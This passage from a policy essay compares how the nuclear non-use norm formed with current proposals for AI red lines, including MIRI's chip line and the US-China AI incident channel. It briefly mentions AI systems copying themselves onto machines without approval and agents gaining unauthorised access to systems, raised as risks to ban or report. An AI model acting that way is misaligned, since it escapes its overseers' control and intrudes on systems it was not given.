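The administration also never found a suitable battle in which to use nuclear weapons. In 1954, when Vietnamese forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs discussed using atomic bombs there, partly to make such use internationally acceptable. A Chinese invasion of Quemoy, a small island held by Taiwan's government, might have been an even better opportunity. Nuclear weapons fired at ships and beaches would have killed few civilians, and Schelling thought Eisenhower might have authorised them. If China had invaded, small nuclear weapons might have become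 normal in the 1950s. It didn't, so the line against using them came to be accepted partly through luck.

### Nineteen years without nuclear use

Schelling himself had once proposed crossing the nuclear line. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) describes a memo on Berlin that Schelling wrote in July 1961 and Kennedy read that month. Schelling argued that any nuclear use should aim to show the Soviet leaders how dangerous the crisis had become, and that destroying the target was incidental. On Gavin's reading, this meant being prepared to explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory as a demonstration, presumably once the West was losing a conventional battle.

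Paul Nitze later called this "a mug's game". If one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first might reply with twelve, until one side launched everything while it still had the advantage. The EPSILON 72 players had much the same fear.

As late as 1966, in *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that a conflict with China might be serious enough to justify "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions". He already recognized a tradition but weighed it against other considerations, whereas by 2005 he was calling it a treasure.

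Meanwhile, governments were spending heavily on the assumption that the line would hold. From 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, pressed NATO to build up its conventional forces so that it would rely less on nuclear weapons. Soviet officials publicly denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they bought expensive aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. Schelling pointed out that the ability to carry such bombs would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. He considered the spending a form of arms control that neither side acknowledged.

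In September 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give military commanders more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. Johnson added that no country had used nuclear weapons against another for nineteen years, and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order.

Eisenhower had tried and failed to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. Johnson's statements helped to keep them special, which was easier because people could already see that countries weren't using them. Later wars added to this record of non-use. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. None of their opponents had nuclear weapons, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation can't fully explain the restraint.

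### A taboo or a tradition

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that people came to regard using nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not do. Peace movements, non-nuclear countries and diplomats at the United Nations spread this belief, at first against the wishes of the American government. Officials had to take account of public opinion, and some eventually came to feel bound by the prohibition themselves.

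T. V. Paul describes a restraint weaker than a taboo in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Nuclear states kept their war plans, and several kept the option of using the weapons first, which would be odd if a taboo bound them. Paul thinks leaders held back because they feared the weapons' terrible effects and the damage to their country's reputation. Each time they held back, it became harder for the next leader to break with the habit.

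If Tannenwald is right, two governments can't create a strong line just by announcing one, because much of its force comes from people they don't control. Campaigners can try to create one, but they may wait a generation for results. On Paul's account, governments can start as soon as they like by visibly holding back, but the result is a habit that a desperate leader might break.

Pauly's game records fit Paul's account somewhat better than Tannenwald's, at least for the years up to 1972, because players talked about reputation more often than ethics. But players hardly ever raised the danger of setting a precedent, which counts against Paul's account, since a tradition is made of precedents. Tannenwald's account more easily explains Dulles, who was already complaining about a taboo when the tradition was only eight years old.

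### What gave the nuclear line its force

Both accounts depend on an event that everyone can recognise. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the world what a nuclear explosion does, and no government could use a nuclear weapon in battle and pass it off as something else.

Accepted lines also depend on restraint by governments that were tempted to cross them. American restraint in Korea and Vietnam did much to strengthen the line against using nuclear weapons, because the United States had the weapons and was not winning. Most countries have never had nuclear weapons, so their not using them does nothing to strengthen the line.

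Treaties helped the line against using nuclear weapons gain acceptance, though they didn't ban the weapons' use in war. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 make sense only if nuclear weapons are a category of their own. Schelling thought the best argument for the later Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was that ratification by nearly two hundred countries would strengthen the belief that nobody should use the weapons. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999.

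People protected the line from harmless exceptions too. In the 1970s some engineers proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously reject the idea, without feeling any need to argue, because even good nuclear explosions would get people used to them.

It was easy to check whether a country had used nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack on a city is obvious. Checking compliance with the related treaties was harder and required seismographs to detect tests and inspectors to track nuclear material. A line on AI training or research would need that kind of checking from the beginning.

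### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the campaign closest to Tannenwald's route. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations had signed it. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

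The call left governments to choose the lines, but its organisers gave examples, including a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. Both are easier to understand than a limit expressed as a number of operations. People could also recognise that an AI system had copied itself onto machines nobody had given it, at least once someone found the copies.

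The United States openly opposed such an agreement as the deadline approached. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump declared that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. An agreement that included the United States was therefore very unlikely by the end of 2026.

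The campaign could still be useful even if it misses its deadline. The Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a Soviet-backed petition against atomic weapons, claimed hundreds of millions of signatures and produced no ban. Three years later Dulles was complaining about the taboo against using them. Nobody can say how much the petition contributed to that taboo, but on Tannenwald's account such campaigns work by making an act shameful long before they make it illegal.

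### A line at chips and datacentres

The earlier line that MIRI suggested, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, is easy to recognise. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a factory for them takes years to build, so a rival would have much more warning than a training run would give.

It does badly on restraint, because both countries are trying to get more chips. American export controls look a little like a line at this point, but the United States imposes them on China. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the best processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they are ordering few because China is building its own chip industry. The United States has also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through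 datacentres abroad. These controls give China a reason to build the factories that a shared line would limit.

MIRI accepts that its line would delay some of the benefits of AI, and it wants research on adding inducements, such as a promise to share those benefits. It also notes that neither country is likely to be content with its present position. This is a serious difficulty for any tacit line. The two sides in the Camp David games could return to where they started, but a freeze on chips would leave one country permanently behind.

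MIRI's essay begins with a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, called for a moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that the countries that signed should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. Drawing the line earlier, at chip production, would still leave the problem of enforcement. If sabotage and sanctions failed, defending that line might mean crossing the much older one against bombing another great power.

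### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have taken a route closer to Paul's, starting with talks between governments. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

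ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government wrote of an AI dialogue. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the sense that worries Hendrycks and his colleagues. The announcements otherwise match closely. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither government names anything it will not do.

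According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said that AI must always stay under human control.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not authorise major operations by itself. This would be broader than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis because, according to VOA, no written statement after the talks included it. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, China's account said that both countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The report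 also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

The September announcements had promised another exchange by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, since there seems to be no public account of it. Neither government is known to have named a limit on training, capabilities or attacks on the other's AI projects.

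Such a limit was probably never on the agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. The Chinese commentary in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for the talks to settle what counts as a "major risk", which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, and which incidents each side must report and how soon.

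A threshold for reporting is useful for two rivals to agree on, even though it marks when to call the other side rather than when to stop. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both are events rather than points on a scale. They would also cover intrusions that nobody ordered, where a quick call might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack.

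Over time, the channel could also help each government learn what to expect from the other. The Chinese commentary points out that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which depends on reports. If the two governments handled ten such incidents calmly, officials on both sides would have some idea of what the other regards as an accident and what it regards as an attack. Expectations of that kind made the nuclear line work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

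So far the channel is mostly an intention. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo adds that both would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations will allow.

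### Decades for one line, months for another

The main objection to all these efforts is that there isn't enough time. The nuclear line had held for nineteen years when Johnson spoke, and has now held for more than eighty. By contrast, Anthropic's measure of how much of its research is led by AI changed dramatically in six months. A capability that sounds alarming at one summit may be in an ordinary product by the next.

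Governments can name a limit before a crisis begins instead of waiting for a tradition to form. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United Nations called on all states to refrain. A treaty followed in 1967. Both countries gave up little by making this promise, because neither had put such weapons in orbit and both saw little use for them.

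A named limit can also fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. The treaty had no inspections, and Soviet leaders seem to have thought they could gain by cheating.

Field's discussion of von Neumann helps to explain the difference. The table gives invented scores for one government, where higher is better.

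| What the government does | Rival stops at the line | Rival crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the line | 3 | 0 |
| Crosses it, if crossing alone brings victory | 4 | 1 |
| Crosses it, if crossing alone brings disaster | 1 | 1 |

If crossing alone brings victory, the government does better by crossing whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival crosses. The rival reasons the same way, so both cross and each gets 1. Von Neumann thought the nuclear standoff was like this, and if so, no announcement would help. If crossing alone brings disaster, each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Naming a line in advance can then keep both from crossing, because each has reason to expect the other to hold back.

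Field doubts that the threat of retaliation fully explains the peace. Advocates of a first strike wanted one whether their country was ahead or behind, and he concludes that deterrence worked because leaders were not the purely rational, self-interested players the theory assumes.

Whether leaders accept a line on AI depends largely on whether they expect crossing it to bring victory or disaster. A government may expect superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, or it may expect to lose control of the system or provoke devastating sabotage. A president who considers the technology almost completely good probably doesn't expect disaster from crossing, so naming a capability limit now might achieve little even if China agreed.

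The shortage of time also matters more for some lines than for others. Dulles was complaining about the nuclear taboo only eight years after Hiroshima, so people can recognise a line fairly quickly if the thing it marks stays the same. AI capabilities keep changing, but a missile strike on a datacentre will look much the same in 2030 as it does now. Two governments that promised in 2026 not to carry one out would not have to redefine it every six months.
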